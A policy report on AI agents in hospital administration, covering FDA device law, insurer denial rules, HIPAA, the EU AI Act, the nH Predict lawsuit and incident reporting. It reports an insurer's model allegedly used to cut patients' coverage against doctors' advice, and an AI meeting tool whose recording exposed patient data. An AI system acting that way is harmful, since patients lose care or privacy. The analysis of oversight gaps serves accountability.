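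The hospital blocked such tools on its network, updated its training and revised its policies. The meeting lobby and the removal of old access are probably the most useful of all these measures against agents in general, because they don't depend on recognizing a particular product.

### Medical device law

Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a medical device. *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019), guidance from the US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives examples that include software for claims and billing information, appointment schedules and decisions about eligibility for health benefits. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, classes such software as "likely not a device".

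The list of examples does not name prior authorization. Checking coverage and sending a form fit the exclusion well, but judging whether a patient needs a scan fits less well. The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one product can have some functions that are excluded and others that are not. The FDA gives the example of laboratory software, which is not a device when it stores test results but can be one when it analyzes data from a medical device and flags an abnormal value.

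A booking agent could cross the same line. Offering a caller a Tuesday appointment is administrative work, but deciding that the caller's chest pain can wait until then is a clinical judgment. Separate rules exclude some software that supports clinical decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), such software must meet four criteria, and the FDA's January revision kept many existing policies. Under the statute, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation, so advice given directly to a patient does not qualify.

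The FDA can bring an administrative function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and follows the required procedure. Until then, a vendor can sell a purely administrative agent without showing the FDA how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Rules on insurers' decisions

Federal rules are stricter about denials by Medicare Advantage plans. The regulation in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* requires a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review a medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. The *Code of Federal Regulations* also requires each plan to employ a licensed physician as medical director to ensure that these decisions are clinically accurate. *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, in the government's online eCFR, requires plans to cover the basic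 Medicare benefits.

The Medicare agency, CMS, said in a February 2024 memo that health plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), the memo bars plans from using an algorithm that bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) adds that the memo makes the plan responsible for its software's compliance, so a plan cannot satisfy CMS by blaming its vendor.

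Several states have similar laws for the insurers they regulate:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.
- Texas's SB 815 bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually.

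These laws have large gaps. They generally don't cover health plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The laws mainly cover denials, so a plan can usually automate approvals. Requiring a doctor to review each denial also doesn't ensure that the review is careful.

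The largest gap for hospitals is that these rules apply only to payers. None requires a clinician to check the request that a hospital's agent submits. In the MRI example, a human reviewer at the payer could correctly refuse the wrong scan, and the patient's care would be delayed even though everyone had followed the rules. A payer's deadline does not help if the agent never submits the request, because the time limit starts only after submission.

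### Privacy law and the EU AI Act

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to administrative agents whether or not they are devices. A vendor that handles patient records for a hospital must usually sign a contract accepting privacy duties, and the hospital must limit and record access to electronic records. Tsipursky points out that federal audit guidance already covers access by software as well as people, and that under it, organizations should distinguish read-only access from permission to modify. The guidance also emphasizes unique identifiers and reviewable activity logs, which is a strong reason to avoid shared logins.

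HIPAA protects patients against improper disclosure, but it does little to help when an agent sends the wrong procedure code to the patient's own insurer. If the agent attaches another patient's notes, the submission may be a reportable breach.

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A patient could easily file a claim later than that, so a hospital should keep its logs longer.

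Many administrative agents would not count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services, that triage emergency patients, or that set prices or assess risk in health insurance. It does not mention ordinary appointment booking or billing, and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. From August 2026, a separate duty requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty would cover an agent that phones patients.

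The original Act set August 2, 2026, as the date its high-risk rules would apply to the listed uses, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. A European hospital should check the amended text of Article 113, which sets the dates, before relying on either timetable.

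### The lawsuits over algorithmic denials

The best-known American lawsuits concern predictive models rather than language model agents. In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege the insurer used these estimates to cut off coverage against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth has said the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI* (2024) describes similar class actions against more than one insurer.

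The nH Predict tool is a predictive model and, unlike an agent, does not operate software or submit forms. A ruling about it could still affect agents, because the dispute is about whether an insurer let software replace the clinical judgment it had promised its members.

In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the court could examine whether they had done so. The court did not decide whether the tool had wrongly denied anyone care.

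The families also allege that the tool has an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appealed denials were overturned. They also say that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate cannot be applied to all denials. Still, both figures together suggest that many patients with good grounds for an appeal never file one.

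Even with the insurer's records, a court may struggle to separate the software's influence from the reviewer's. Doctors in Medicare's WISeR trial faced the same problem with their faulty denials. An insurer's log would need to record the software's suggestion, the reviewer's decision, and how long the reviewer had the file open.

### How incidents come to light

The United States has no single system for collecting the errors of administrative agents. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices to the FDA, but this duty doesn't cover most administrative agents because office software is excluded. HIPAA requires a hospital to notify patients of a privacy breach within 60 days of discovering it. Hospitals can report safety problems to patient safety organizations, but these reports are voluntary and confidential, so other hospitals may never learn which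 product was involved.

| What the agent did | Who would probably hear about it |
|---|---|
| Sent one patient's notes to another patient's insurer | The patient and federal privacy officials |
| Requested the wrong scan, which the payer refused | The hospital's billing staff |
| Never submitted a request | Perhaps nobody, until the patient calls |
| Filled in a wrong code that a clerk corrected | The clerk |

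The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, generally within 15 days. This rule would not cover a booking or billing agent that is not high-risk. Some local arrangements go further, such as Utah's acne pilot, which includes monthly reports to the state.

This year CMS began requiring insurers to publish some figures on their prior authorization decisions. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports on an analysis of these figures by KFF, a health policy research group. Insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025, and the rates for major insurers ranged from 2% to 25%. But nobody can tell from a denial rate whether software was involved. If a hospital's agent files the wrong code and the insurer correctly denies the request,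 the hospital's mistake raises the insurer's denial rate.

Public collections of incidents include only problems that someone noticed and wrote about. The Ontario letter is in one of them, the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. The hospital learned of the recording only because the tool emailed its summary to the participants. On December 17, 2024, 12 weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to the patients.

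A hospital can keep its own register of agent errors. The register should include errors that staff caught in time, because a wrong code that one clerk corrects may get past another. Each entry should give the agent's version, the action, the effect on the patient, how long the error lasted and who discovered it. If the hospital shares these entries with its vendor and the vendor's other customers, they may learn that an error that seemed isolated comes from a fault in the product.
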